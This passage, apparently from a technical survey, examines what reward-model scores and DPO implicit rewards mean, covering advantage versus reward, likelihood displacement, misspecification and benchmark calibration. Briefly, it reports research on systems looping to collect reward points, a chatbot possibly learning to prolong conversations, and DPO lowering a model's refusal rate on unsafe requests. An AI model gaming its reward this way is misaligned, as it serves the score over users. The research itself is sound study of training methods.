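The larger limitation is that the researchers constructed the circular preferences from existing ratings by switching criteria between pairs, so that A might beat B on honesty while B beat C on helpfulness. The experiment shows that single scores can't represent such preferences, but not how often labellers have them. On RewardBench, a standard test of picking the better of two responses, the more flexible model gained 7.4 percentage points when built on a language model with 2 billion parameters, but only 1.3 points with one of 8 billion, where single scores seem to lose little accuracy. RewardBench may also be a poor test for circular preferences, since many of its pairs set a correct answer against a flawed one.

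### A reward or an advantage?

In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (2023), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues question what people are judging when they compare two pieces of behaviour. For example, a robot might lose a point for every step it takes before reaching its goal. Two short clips might each show it taking two steps, and so losing two points, but in one it walks towards the goal and in the other it walks away. The usual theory assumes that people add up the rewards within each clip, so it predicts that they would choose the two clips equally often. Most people would surely choose the clip in which the robot walks towards the goal.

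Knox and colleagues suggest that people choose by regret, meaning how much worse the behaviour is than the best available. Walking away costs the robot four points in total, two for the wasted steps and two for retracing them. Walking towards the goal costs it nothing. If people choose this way, the standard loss doesn't recover a reward. It recovers an approximation of what reinforcement-learning researchers call the optimal advantage:

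A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

Here V*(s) is the total future reward from acting as well as possible starting in situation s, and Q*(s, a) is the total from taking action a first and then acting as well as possible. The best action has an advantage of zero, however good or bad the situation is.

For a chatbot, the situation is the conversation so far and the action is its next reply. An advantage measures how far a reply falls short of the best one available. The best possible reply to someone who has missed every deadline for their appeal therefore has an advantage of zero, and so does the best possible wedding toast, though the two users may feel very differently about what they get. A developer couldn't learn how pleased people are from even an accurate advantage.

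This interpretation would justify how developers already train chatbots, with no change to the code. They usually train a chatbot to maximize the score of each reply on its own, without regard to later turns, which Knox and colleagues call "an unexplained decision". If the score is an advantage, the decision makes sense because the score already includes the reply's effects on later turns. A clarifying question such as "Which town are you in?" can therefore score well even though it gives the user no information.

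The free constant can cause trouble when a system treats an advantage as a reward and adds up scores over many steps. With exact advantages, the best action in every situation scores zero, so prolonging a task gains nothing. If the learned values are all slightly too high, the system may go in a loop to collect points and never finish. Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 trials in small simulated grids. In 75 of them, performance differed depending on whether the system treated the learned function as a reward or as an advantage. The researchers correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of these, based on whether the system could gain points by looping. By analogy, a chatbot that maximized its total score over a conversation might learn to keep the user talking.

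A program that followed the regret theory generated the preferences in these experiments, so the results show what happens if the theory is true. The argument that people choose by regret comes from the team's earlier work, and they don't claim that the theory describes every human preference. The two theories agree when both responses answer the same prompt and the conversation ends there, because the reward and the advantage then differ only by a constant for the prompt, which comparisons can't determine.

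### When only the order matters

A developer who only wants a better chatbot may not need to care about any of this. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs order consistency, which means that whenever one response is truly better than another, it gets the higher score. The model doesn't need to predict how often people choose A over B. By this standard, scores of 50, 3 and −7 are as good as 2, 1 and 0 for the same three responses. Sun and colleagues compare this with image classifiers and similar networks, which engineers value for accurate labels even though their confidence scores are often too high.

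If only the order of the scores matters, developers don't need the Bradley–Terry model either. Sun and colleagues propose training an ordinary classifier to label each response separately as chosen or rejected, and using its log odds as the score. They compared this method with Bradley–Terry in more than 12,000 training runs and present it as a more flexible alternative.

The argument clearly works for best-of-N selection but is less secure for reinforcement learning, which maximizes an average. Suppose one policy's responses always score 1.0, while another's score 0 half the time and 3.0 the other half. The second policy has the higher average, 1.5. Changing the 3.0 to 1.5 keeps the responses in the same order but lowers the second policy's average to 0.75, below the first's. Sun and colleagues limit their claim to selection from samples and to similar one-step problems.

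Order consistency preserves part of the most modest reading of a score, which is that it predicts labellers' choices. The higher-scored response can be the one labellers would usually pick, even if the margin misstates how often they would pick it. This requires the labellers' choices to follow a single order. Otherwise the model's ranking can differ from the majority's choice, as with the five parking labellers, where the model ranks B first but a majority picks A.

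The argument doesn't show that a score measures a level of approval, because an order only ranks answers. The best of five answers comes first whether all five are terrible or all five are excellent. On informed approval, Sun and colleagues assume that labellers pick the truly better response at least half the time, and more reliably as the gap in quality grows. That is plausible for many everyday questions, but it fails for the parking answers, where three of five labellers chose the one that would make the user miss the deadline.

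### Data that could establish a level of approval

Labellers could connect the scales of different prompts by comparing responses across them. Sun and colleagues note that the theory doesn't require both responses to answer the same question. If labellers compared the parking answers with the wedding toasts, a single free constant for the whole scale would replace the two independent ones. Because that constant would still be arbitrary, no particular score would separate good responses from bad ones.

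Sun and colleagues also expect these labels to be more accurate, because responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality. In one example, labellers choose correctly 67.5% of the time, rising to 77.8% when the spread of quality doubles. But the calculation assumes that labellers can compare an answer about parking with a toast as easily as they can compare two answers about parking. It also seems to conflict with their finding that margins are easier to estimate when two responses are close in quality.

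Absolute ratings measure approval more directly than comparisons do. Suppose the five labellers rate each parking answer from 1 to 7. The three who take the answers at face value give A, B and C ratings of 6, 5 and 3. The two who look up the limit give them 1, 6 and 4. The averages are 4.0 for A, 5.4 for B and 3.4 for C. A network trained to minimize its squared error on such ratings will learn these averages, because the mean minimizes the average squared distance to a set of ratings. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this works even with hidden context, where comparisons fail. Developers could then compare B's 5.4 with the average rating of a response to a different prompt, such as a wedding toast.

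That comparison is only meaningful if labellers use the scale in the same way. One person's 5 may be another's 6, and someone may rate toasts more generously than legal information. This is partly why Ziegler and colleagues preferred comparisons. An average also hides disagreement. A's average of 4.0 makes it look mediocre, although nobody rated it anywhere near 4.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* tries to keep the convenience of comparisons while adding a small amount of absolute data. Its reward model estimates how likely a response is to deserve each rating from 1 to 9. Some training pairs also have quality labels, which tie bad responses to ratings of 1 to 3, normal ones to 4 to 6, and good ones to 7 to 9. In a test on 100 good and 100 bad responses chosen by experts, the model trained with quality labels mostly scored the good ones between 7 and 9 and the bad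 ones between 1 and 3.

A version trained without quality labels also tended to score good responses above 5 and bad ones below. Its preference data contained no quality levels, so they must have come from elsewhere. The most likely source is the underlying language model, which the researchers prompt for a rating in ordinary digits and whose training text contained many ratings. These levels are a useful starting point, but they don't measure what these labellers approve of.

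Responses that experts pick as clearly good or clearly bad are also an easy test. A harder test used 500 role-playing prompts with 5 to 10 replies each, where a reply picked at random was bad 69% of the time. With quality labels, the highest-scoring reply was good for 55.8% of prompts, compared with 51.2% for a standard Bradley–Terry model, but it was still bad for about 41%. For general questions, the researchers used rough labels from an AI system with some manual correction, and they suspect that errors in these labels explain why the method didn't help on every benchmark.

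Even perfect ratings would show how much people approved of an answer only under the conditions in which they rated it. Three of the five labellers gave the 28-day answer a 6 because they hadn't looked up the limit. If all five had looked it up and rated the answer as the two careful labellers did, its average rating would have been 1.

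## What the mathematics says an implicit reward can mean

An implicit reward comes from applying a formula to a language model's probabilities, so its meaning depends on how the formula is derived and under what assumptions.

### Deriving the formula

Fix a prompt x, and suppose every possible response y has a reward r(x, y). Reinforcement learning with a penalty looks for the policy π that maximizes the average, over its own responses, of

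r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution to this problem. Multiply the reference model's probability of each response by exp(r(x, y)/β), so that responses with high rewards gain the most. Then divide by the total, Z(x), so that the probabilities add up to 1:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

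r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

This equation also shows why π* is the best policy. Substituting its expression for r(x, y) into the objective cancels the reference probabilities and leaves β · log Z(x), which doesn't depend on the policy, minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. A KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so any policy other than π* does worse.

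The first term on the right of the rearranged equation is the implicit reward, which anyone with both models can compute. Computing the other term, β · log Z(x), is infeasible for a real chatbot because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 responses of just ten tokens.

DPO avoids the problem because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β · log Z(x), and it disappears when one subtracts them:

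r(x, A) − r(x, B) = β · log( π*(A|x) / π_ref(A|x) ) − β · log( π*(B|x) / π_ref(B|x) )

DPO puts the policy in training in place of π* and fits this margin to the recorded choices. For the result to recover the margins of the true reward, several things have to hold:

- Labellers' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with one reward for each response.
- The reference model gives every response some probability, however small. Otherwise the ratio is undefined.
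- The policy can take any form, including exactly π*.
- Training finds the lowest possible loss, and there are enough comparisons to determine the margin between any two responses.
- Whoever computes the implicit reward uses the same β and the same reference model as in training.

Under these conditions, an implicit margin, like an explicit one, equals the log odds of the choice. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, work out how labelling errors shift it. If 90% of people really prefer one response, the margin should be 2.2. If 20% of labels are flipped by accident, only 74% of the recorded choices favour that response, and the margin falls to 1.0.

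Labelling errors that mostly favour one answer can reverse the sign of the margin, for example when most labellers miss the mistake in the confident parking answer. DPO therefore provides no more information about informed approval than a reward model does.

The smaller β is, the further the policy has to move to produce a given margin. At β = 0.1, predicting that 73% of labellers will choose A takes a margin of 1.0, so training has to make A about 22,000 times as likely relative to B as it was before. Spread over 100 tokens, this is a change of only about 10% in the relative probability at each token.

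### What an implicit reward of zero means

Adding a constant to every explicit score on a prompt doesn't change the choices the scores predict. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, among all the rewards that predict the same choices, exactly one can be written as β times a log-ratio of two probability distributions, the one for which β · log Z(x) is zero. DPO uses that form, so its implicit reward has a definite zero point on every prompt.

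The zero point of the implicit reward does not depend on whether people like the response. Suppose β is 1 and the reference model writes only two answers to a prompt, each half the time. If their true rewards are 2.0 and 1.0, β · log Z(x) is 1.62, and the implicit rewards are 0.38 and −0.62. Suppose a second prompt also has only two answers, equally likely, which are wedding toasts with true rewards of 7.0 and 6.0. Then β · log Z(x) is 6.62, and the implicit rewards are again 0.38 and −0.62.

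The quantity β · log Z(x) is a kind of average of the reward over the reference model's responses, weighted towards those with the highest reward. Subtracting it from the reward gives the implicit reward, which measures how a response compares with what the reference model would have written. A poor answer can get a positive implicit reward if the reference model's usual answers are worse.

Because no probability can exceed 1, an implicit reward also can't exceed β · log(1/π_ref(y|x)). At β = 0.1, the limit is 0.39 for a response to which the reference model gives a probability of 0.02, and 0.07 for one with a probability of 0.5. If the reference model already gave the ideal answer every time, training couldn't make that answer more likely, so the answer's implicit reward could never rise above zero. Implicit rewards therefore can't be read as levels of approval, even when every assumption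 of the derivation holds.

### Preferred responses with negative rewards

DPO can also lower the probability of the response that labellers preferred. Suppose β is 0.1 and both responses in a pair start with a probability of 0.02. After training, the chosen response has fallen to 0.01 and the rejected one to 0.001. Their implicit rewards are

chosen: 0.1 · log(0.01/0.02) ≈ −0.07

rejected: 0.1 · log(0.001/0.02) ≈ −0.30

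The margin is 0.23, so the model predicts that 56% of labellers would pick the chosen response. Both rewards are negative, even though people preferred one response. The loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.58, although the policy is now half as likely to generate the chosen response. A policy that had raised the chosen response's probability to 0.04 and cut the rejected one's to 0.004 would have the same margin and loss.

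The two responses have together lost 0.029 of probability, which other responses must have gained. If a third response gained all of it, rising from 0.01 to 0.039, its implicit reward would be 0.14. It would then rank above the preferred response, although no labeller had seen it.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this fall in the probability of preferred responses "likelihood displacement". In a very simple test, they asked three language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to say in one word whether they agreed with a statement. After a round of ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred words, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt with one preferred and one rejected word. The preferred word's probability fell by at least 0.21 in every run.

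The loss was sometimes harmless. When the researchers trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to variants such as "yes". The loss was harmful when the two words were close in meaning. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 and raised that of "Yes".

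This seems strange because the DPO loss pushes the log probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. But both pushes act on the same network. A language model computes each word's probability from the product of its hidden state and a list of numbers belonging to that word. In a toy version, the hidden state is a single number, and so is each word's list, with −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes". Increasing the hidden state makes "No" more likely relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but it also makes "Yes" more likely than before relative to both. Real models use thousands of numbers per word and adjust those numbers as well, but Razin and colleagues show that the same interference can occur.

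For longer responses, their analysis predicts more displacement when the model's hidden states for the two responses are similar. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a standard set of them fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the training pairs with the most similar hidden states prevented the drop, and worked better than adding a loss term that rewards high probability for the chosen response.

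Displacement also affects responses outside the training data. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that DPO made both chosen and rejected responses to test prompts much less likely.

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) argues that the average implicit reward of the chosen responses should be negative when the reference model is prepared in a common way. Many developers first fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses, so these resemble its own output. Averaged over the reference model's own output, the implicit reward equals −β times the KL divergence between the reference model and the policy, which is negative as soon as training has changed the policy. The same should then hold for the chosen responses.

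The identity is exact, but applying it to the chosen responses assumes that the fine-tuned reference model reproduces their distribution, which it does only approximately. The identity also doesn't determine the reward of any particular response. The researchers' experiment still fits the argument. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts. The implicit rewards of both chosen and rejected summaries fell when they fine-tuned the model first, but the chosen summaries kept rewards above zero when they skipped that step. So the sign of the implicit rewards for the same human choices depended on how the researchers had prepared the reference model.

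### Any two models define a reward

The formula for the implicit reward has no term for labellers' judgments. For any two language models π and π_ref that can produce the same texts, we can define the reward of a response as β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under π to its probability under π_ref. Z(x) is then the sum of π's probabilities, which is 1, and the solution derived above is π itself. Every language model is therefore the optimal policy for some reward, whichever such model serves as the reference.

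Suppose someone fine-tunes a chatbot on pirate novels, and a parking answer that opens with "Arr" becomes 1,000 times as likely. At β = 0.1, the answer's implicit reward is 0.1 × ln 1,000 ≈ 0.69. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives a 67% chance that a labeller would choose it over an answer whose probability hasn't changed. No labeller's comparison went into that figure, and it depends on β as well as the two models. With β = 1 it would be 99.9%. DPO fixes β before training and fits the policy to labellers' choices at that value, but there is no correct β for two arbitrary models.

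So a log-ratio alone isn't evidence of approval. Rafailov and colleagues' subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", is also true of the pirate chatbot. The training data, together with tests on choices the model hasn't seen, can connect an implicit reward to human preferences.

An explicit reward model with random weights also outputs a score for every response, but few people would take that score seriously. The log-ratio between two ordinary chatbots, however, looks meaningful because it measures how much more likely one model is to produce a given text than the other. That difference may reflect people's choices, a change of writing style or a bug in the training code.

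The choices used in DPO training may not have been made by people. *DPO-Shift* notes that UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, contains responses from several language models, and that GPT-4 selected which to mark as chosen. An implicit reward trained on this dataset primarily predicts GPT-4's selections, and it predicts people's choices only to the extent that people agree with GPT-4.

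### When the policy can't represent the reward

The derivation assumes that the policy can take any form. A real network has a fixed number of parameters, far smaller than the number of possible responses, so changing the probability of one response usually changes others too. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) examines what DPO learns when the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters can express the true reward.

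DPO provably selects the reward whose predicted choices come closest to the real ones, among the rewards the policy can express. Pairs that appear more often in the data count for more. This weighting makes no difference if the policy can express the true reward, but otherwise the result can depend on which pairs the developer happened to collect.

Their example has a single prompt and three responses, A, B and C (not the parking answers), with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. θ starts at 0, so all three are equally likely at first. The only way to make A more likely is to increase θ, which makes B less likely.

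Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. Labellers choose A in 73% of them, so DPO increases θ until the margin between A and C is 1.0. That fixes the other margins as well:

| Pair | Labellers' choices | DPO's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against C | 73% choose A | 73% choose A |
| A against B | 27% choose A | 88% choose A |
| B against C | 88% choose B | 27% choose B |

The implicit reward now ranks the best response last. If β is 10, training on accurate preferences lowers the probability of B from 33% to 30% and the policy's average true reward from 2.00 to 1.97. More comparisons in the same proportions wouldn't help, since the calculation already assumes unlimited data.

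Checking the example confirms the reversal and shows that it happens at any β, because the margins are exactly proportional to θ. Gopalan and colleagues' general analysis uses an approximation that requires a large β. The reversal does require the A–C pair to appear more than about 3.6 times as often as each of the other two, a threshold found by setting the slope of the loss at θ = 0 to zero. If all three pairs were equally common, DPO would decrease θ and make B the most likely response.

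The paper contrasts this with two-stage training, in which developers first fit a reward model and then optimize the policy. With an accurate reward model, reinforcement learning would decrease θ and raise the average reward. The comparison is set up in favour of the two-stage method, because the reward model can give the three responses any scores while the policy has only one parameter. In practice, reward models are networks with limits too. If the data contained no comparisons with B, a reward model would also have to extrapolate B's score.

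It is also unclear how much the argument matters for large models. A chatbot has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, but usually far more than there are pairs in its training data, as the researchers note. It may therefore be able to fit the margins of all its training pairs. The restriction would then mainly affect the implicit rewards of responses that no labeller compared, which change as a side effect of fitting those pairs.

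Gopalan and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that it matters. Their method, AuxDPO, modifies DPO by giving each training response an extra adjustable number, so the policy no longer has to account for every choice on its own. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Its accuracy was 25.4% before preference training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. However, the extra numbers could have helped for other reasons, such as absorbing errors in the labels.

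### Is the equivalence with reward-model training conditional?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a broader claim that doesn't depend on the policy being limited, in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. They say DPO and two-stage training optimize the same objective only if, for every pair in the data, the optimal policy π* gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one.

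This condition can easily fail. Suppose the true margin is 0.5, β is 0.1, and the reference model is 1,000 times as likely to write the rejected response as the chosen one. The optimal policy improves the odds of the chosen response by a factor of e^5, or about 148, but is still about seven times as likely to write the rejected response, because a bigger change would increase the penalty more than the reward. According to Yang and colleagues, DPO targets a different policy in such cases.

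We can check this with the DPO loss. If the true margin is 0.5, labellers choose the better response 62% of the time. Averaged over those votes, the loss is lowest when the implicit margin is also 0.5, which at β = 0.1 again means raising the odds of the better response over the other by a factor of 148. DPO and two-stage training arrive at the same policy even though the condition fails.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the substitution behind DPO is valid whichever response the optimal policy favours. They conclude that the methods agree when the condition holds and differ when it fails, but the two halves of their proof assume different labels. The first half uses votes that split as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, while the second counts only votes for the chosen response. Whether or not the condition holds, the methods agree if the votes split as predicted, and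 neither DPO nor a reward model has a finite optimum if the votes are unanimous. The theorem therefore doesn't hold as stated.

A positive implicit margin means that training has shifted the odds towards the chosen response, but the policy may still be more likely to write the rejected one. For example, if the rejected response starts out e^50 times as likely as the chosen one, then at β = 0.1 the margin has to reach 5 before the two are equally likely. A margin of 5 corresponds to a prediction that 99.3% of labellers would pick the chosen response.

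Yang and colleagues estimate that their condition fails for 45.5% of pairs with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a common dataset. They interpret these cases as misalignment of the reference model, but this is doubtful. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long response usually has a much lower probability than a short one, however good it is. The estimate also uses reward margins that average only 0.02, which, taken literally, would mean that labellers are split almost evenly on a typical pair.

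In another experiment, they spoiled the reference model by fine-tuning it on rejected responses, using 20% to 40% of the data. They then trained with DPO and with their own method, which adds a required margin to the loss. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark where another language model judges the responses, DPO's length-corrected win rate was 15% to 17%, and their method's was 24% to 28%. The results suggest that a required margin helps when the reference model is poor, but can't confirm the theorem, because the experiment didn't include two-stage training from the same spoiled models.

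### Reading the log-ratio token by token

The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the implicit reward of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, each multiplied by β. This makes it tempting to read the number for each token as approval of that word. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues derive what it would be for an optimal policy:

β · log( π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) = r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s)

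Here s is the text so far, a is the next token, and s′ is the text with that token added. V* is the most the policy can still expect to gain from a given point on, counting the penalty. A token's number is any reward it earns directly plus the change it makes in V*. This sum is an advantage, the quantity that Knox and colleagues think people's choices reveal.

If the two earlier answers, with rewards of 2.0 and 1.0, differ only in one word, "28" in the first and "14" in the second, then with β = 1 every token before that word has a log-ratio of zero, because both answers are still possible. The word "28" gets 0.38, the word "14" gets −0.62, and all later tokens get zero. The entire implicit reward therefore falls on that one word, and it favours the wrong answer if the labellers did.

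The 2024 paper tests whether trained models behave like this. The researchers altered a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job offer, changing the salary from $38,000 to $250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. A model trained with DPO on comparisons of entire summaries gave low values to the altered words and left most of the others about the same. The researchers present this as a qualitative result, and it suggests that DPO can locate an error without anyone having marked it, at least in the few examples they show.

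But the token-level reading adds no new information about people. One can move reward from a token to an earlier or later one without changing any response's total, so there is now a free number for every unfinished response instead of one free constant for each prompt. DPO uses the division in which the probabilities of the next token add up to 1 at every step. Infinitely many other divisions predict exactly the same choices, and labellers who compare only complete answers can't show which division, if any, matches what they liked.

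## How well the scores predict fresh human choices

The most direct test of a reward model uses preference pairs it was not trained on. Researchers score both responses in each pair, and the model's accuracy is the percentage of pairs in which the response people chose has the higher score. Guessing would give 50%. Even a perfect reward model would fall short of 100%, because people who compare the same two responses often choose differently.

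### How often labellers agree

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Experts don't seem to agree much more often. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts chose the same report 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. They agreed most about law and science, and least about the arts and daily life.

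A model can predict a labeller's choice better than another labeller can, so a model trained on these labels could exceed the 71.4% that the researchers treat as a "practical upper bound" on accuracy. Suppose that in every pair, 80% of labellers choose the better response. Two labellers both choose it 64% of the time and both choose the other one 4% of the time, so they agree 68% of the time. A model that always picks the better response matches a random labeller 80% of the time.

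How far a perfect model's accuracy can exceed the labellers' agreement rate depends on how their disagreement is spread across pairs. If labellers are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the model can only match their agreement rate. Its advantage is largest if they split in the same proportion on every pair. An agreement rate of 72.6% is therefore compatible with a maximum accuracy anywhere from 73% to 84%, and a rate of 71.4% with one from 71% to 83%. The system built for the research reports reached 65.7%, and its developers attribute most of the remaining error to ambiguous pairs. If the maximum is 83%, about half of the error was avoidable.

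With more votes per pair, researchers can estimate the ceiling more closely. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of AI-generated graphic designs, has five votes on each pair. On average, raters sided with the majority 74.1% of the time, counting their own votes. The researchers calculate that a model that got every clear pair right and guessed on the close ones would score 76.7%, which implies nearly half the pairs were close. They say an accuracy above 78% would probably indicate a mistake, such as test pairs leaking into the training data. Graphic design may divide people more than answers to factual questions do, so these figures don't apply to chatbots.

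Researchers can also raise the maximum achievable accuracy by leaving out the hardest pairs. Anthropic dropped every comparison in which the labeller expressed only the weakest available preference from the dataset in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Many benchmarks drop ties. Accuracy on the remaining pairs, where people had a clear opinion, is higher than it would be across everything that users compare.

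In the same paper, Anthropic's researchers labelled about 320 test pairs and agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63%. They agreed slightly more often with the largest preference model, even though it was trained on the crowdworkers' choices. This may be because a model fitted to thousands of choices averages out some of the mistakes and quirks of individual crowdworkers.

### Calibration

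Accuracy depends only on which score is higher. Researchers test whether the size of the margin is meaningful by measuring calibration, which is how closely the predicted percentages match people's choices.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a score margin of 0.85 predicts that 70% of labellers will choose the higher-scored response. Suppose the test data contain 1,000 pairs with margins close to 0.85. If people chose the higher-scored response in about 700 of them, the reward model is well calibrated at that margin. If they chose it in only 600, the model is overconfident, and if they chose it in 800, it is underconfident. Researchers repeat the count at other margins and compare the results with the formula's predictions.

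A model can be accurate without being calibrated. Doubling every score leaves the order of the responses unchanged, so accuracy stays the same. But the pairs with a margin of 0.85 now have a margin of 1.7, which predicts that people will choose the higher-scored response 84% of the time, when they still choose it 70% of the time.

In 2022, the Anthropic researchers ran this test on comparisons held out from training. A preference model trained only on helpfulness comparisons was very well calibrated. One trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly underconfident, meaning people chose the higher-scored response a little more often than it predicted. The researchers concluded that the scores "faithfully encode the probabilities that humans will prefer specific model samples", at least for responses like those in the training data.

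This is good evidence that a score predicts labellers' choices, which is the most modest reading of it. But the evidence comes from one company's crowdworkers and from models that are now several years old. The researchers also found that accuracy fell when both responses had high scores. They suggest that good responses are harder to tell apart, that the training data contained few of them, and that their scores are close together. Only the first two would be shortcomings of the model, since a well-calibrated model should be less accurate when scores are close. The researchers add that the models become less well calibrated at higher scores, which is where reinforcement learning pushes a chatbot.

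Calibration is also an average over many pairs. Suppose a model predicts that 70% of people will choose the higher-scored response in each of a set of pairs. Everyone chooses it in half of the pairs, but only 40% of people do in the other half. The average is 70%, so the model passes the test even though most people disagree with its ranking of every pair in the second half. Finding such errors requires many votes on each pair, which preference datasets rarely have.

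### Benchmarks and where their labels come from

Developers usually compare reward models on public benchmarks, but accuracy on a benchmark doesn't always mean agreement with people. The response counted as correct may be the one a person chose, the one that matches a known answer, or the one another language model picked.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a two-part benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations. The first part contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, read responses from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. The 6,120 voters wrote prompts in more than 121 languages. Unlike the contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT, they were judging answers to their own questions. The benchmark measures how accurately reward models predict these votes, excluding ties. It measures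 overconfidence only in the ranking of the 20 chatbots that wrote the responses, so it doesn't test whether responses given a 70% chance of being preferred are preferred 70% of the time.

The second part uses questions whose answers a program can check, in maths, science, coding, general knowledge and following precise instructions. Four chatbots each wrote 32 responses to the questions, and the researchers paired correct responses with incorrect ones from the same chatbot. They assume an expert would always prefer the correct response. The best reward model they list, Athene-RM-70B, picked it 69% of the time on average. It scored 79% on competition maths but only 59% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Several well-known reward models scored close to 50% on coding, and one scored 44%, worse than guessing. Developers had trained these models mainly to predict preferences, so the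 results suggest that predicting preferences and recognizing correct answers are different skills.

The newer benchmark from Malik and colleagues, RewardBench 2, uses 1,865 prompts, about 70% written by real chatbot users. In five of its six domains, each prompt comes with one correct response and three incorrect ones, so random guessing would score 25%. No domain measures which response users liked. The table shows how the researchers decided which responses were correct, and how Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the highest average, scored.

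| Domain | How the researchers decided what was correct | Top model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Two language models had to agree | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | A program checked the response | 66.3 |
| Maths | Majority vote among generated answers, then a manual check | 77.6 |
| Safety | GPT-4o applied written criteria, then a manual check | 96.7 |
| Focus | Incorrect responses answered an altered prompt | 98.4 |
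| Ties | The researchers checked the answers by hand | 81.2 |

Malik and colleagues chose this design because they consider preferences too subjective to serve as a target. The benchmark is a reasonable test of whether a reward model can spot mistakes, but it can't measure how well the model predicts people's choices. In the factuality domain, a high score means agreement with two other language models.

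In *DualEval*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) rank chatbots by combining benchmark results with reward-model scores, which take the place of human votes. To see whether the scores were a fair substitute, they compared two reward models with real votes from Chatbot Arena, excluding ties. One was the public Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. The other was a larger private model that Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, had trained on more than five million human preference pairs.

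Accuracy ranged from 57%, for the public model in its worst domain, to 88%, for the private model in its best. The private model did better in all four domains, which were coding, maths, specialist knowledge and everyday questions, but it had the advantage that its training data came from the same website as the test votes. The figures are rough because each domain had only 200 to 500 prompts, and some of those had no usable vote. With 200 pairs, for example, an accuracy of 57% would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

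The public model had scored 78.4 on RewardBench 2, where guessing gives 25%. Its 57% accuracy on human votes is only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. A developer who chose it for its benchmark score could easily overestimate how well it predicts a particular kind of user's choices.

The choice of reward model also changed which chatbots ranked highest. When Li and colleagues ranked 18 chatbots on everyday questions using only reward-model scores, the rankings from the two reward models had a correlation of 0.25, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Both models are meant to capture human preferences, but at least one must be wrong about which chatbots people prefer.

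Li and colleagues also report that their method's predictions are well calibrated. However, they calculated the target percentages from reward-model scores, so this shows only that the method fits the reward model. They also rescaled the scores before converting them to percentages. Halving the scores, for example, would change a predicted 70% win rate to 60%. Only a comparison with human votes could show which percentage is right.

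### Implicit and explicit rewards on the same data

In theory, an implicit reward and an explicit reward model can learn the same margins from the same comparisons. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) were the first to systematically measure the gap between them in practice. They trained both kinds of reward from three language models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, on each of three preference datasets. They tested each one on new pairs from its training dataset and on pairs from five other datasets.

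On new pairs from the training dataset, neither the implicit nor the explicit reward model had a clear advantage, and the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the comparisons. On other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of the comparisons, by three percentage points on average and seven at most. Good accuracy on familiar data could hide the implicit model's weakness on other data. After training on Anthropic's dialogues, the 7-billion-parameter version of Gemma (an open model from Google) had an accuracy on that dataset of 75.3% with implicit rewards and 71.7% with explicit ones. On the other five datasets, its average accuracy was 66.3% with implicit rewards and 68.3% with explicit ones.

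GPT-4 labelled two of the six datasets, so some of these figures measure agreement with GPT-4. The table below shows results for the smallest model, Gemma-2B, using only the cases where people labelled both the training and the test data.

| Trained on | Tested on | Implicit | Explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dialogues | New pairs from the same dataset | 70.8% | 70.4% |
| Anthropic's dialogues | Chatbot Arena | 62.6% | 67.4% |
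| Anthropic's dialogues | Answers to Reddit questions | 59.6% | 59.5% |
| Anthropic's dialogues | Summaries | 56.5% | 55.2% |
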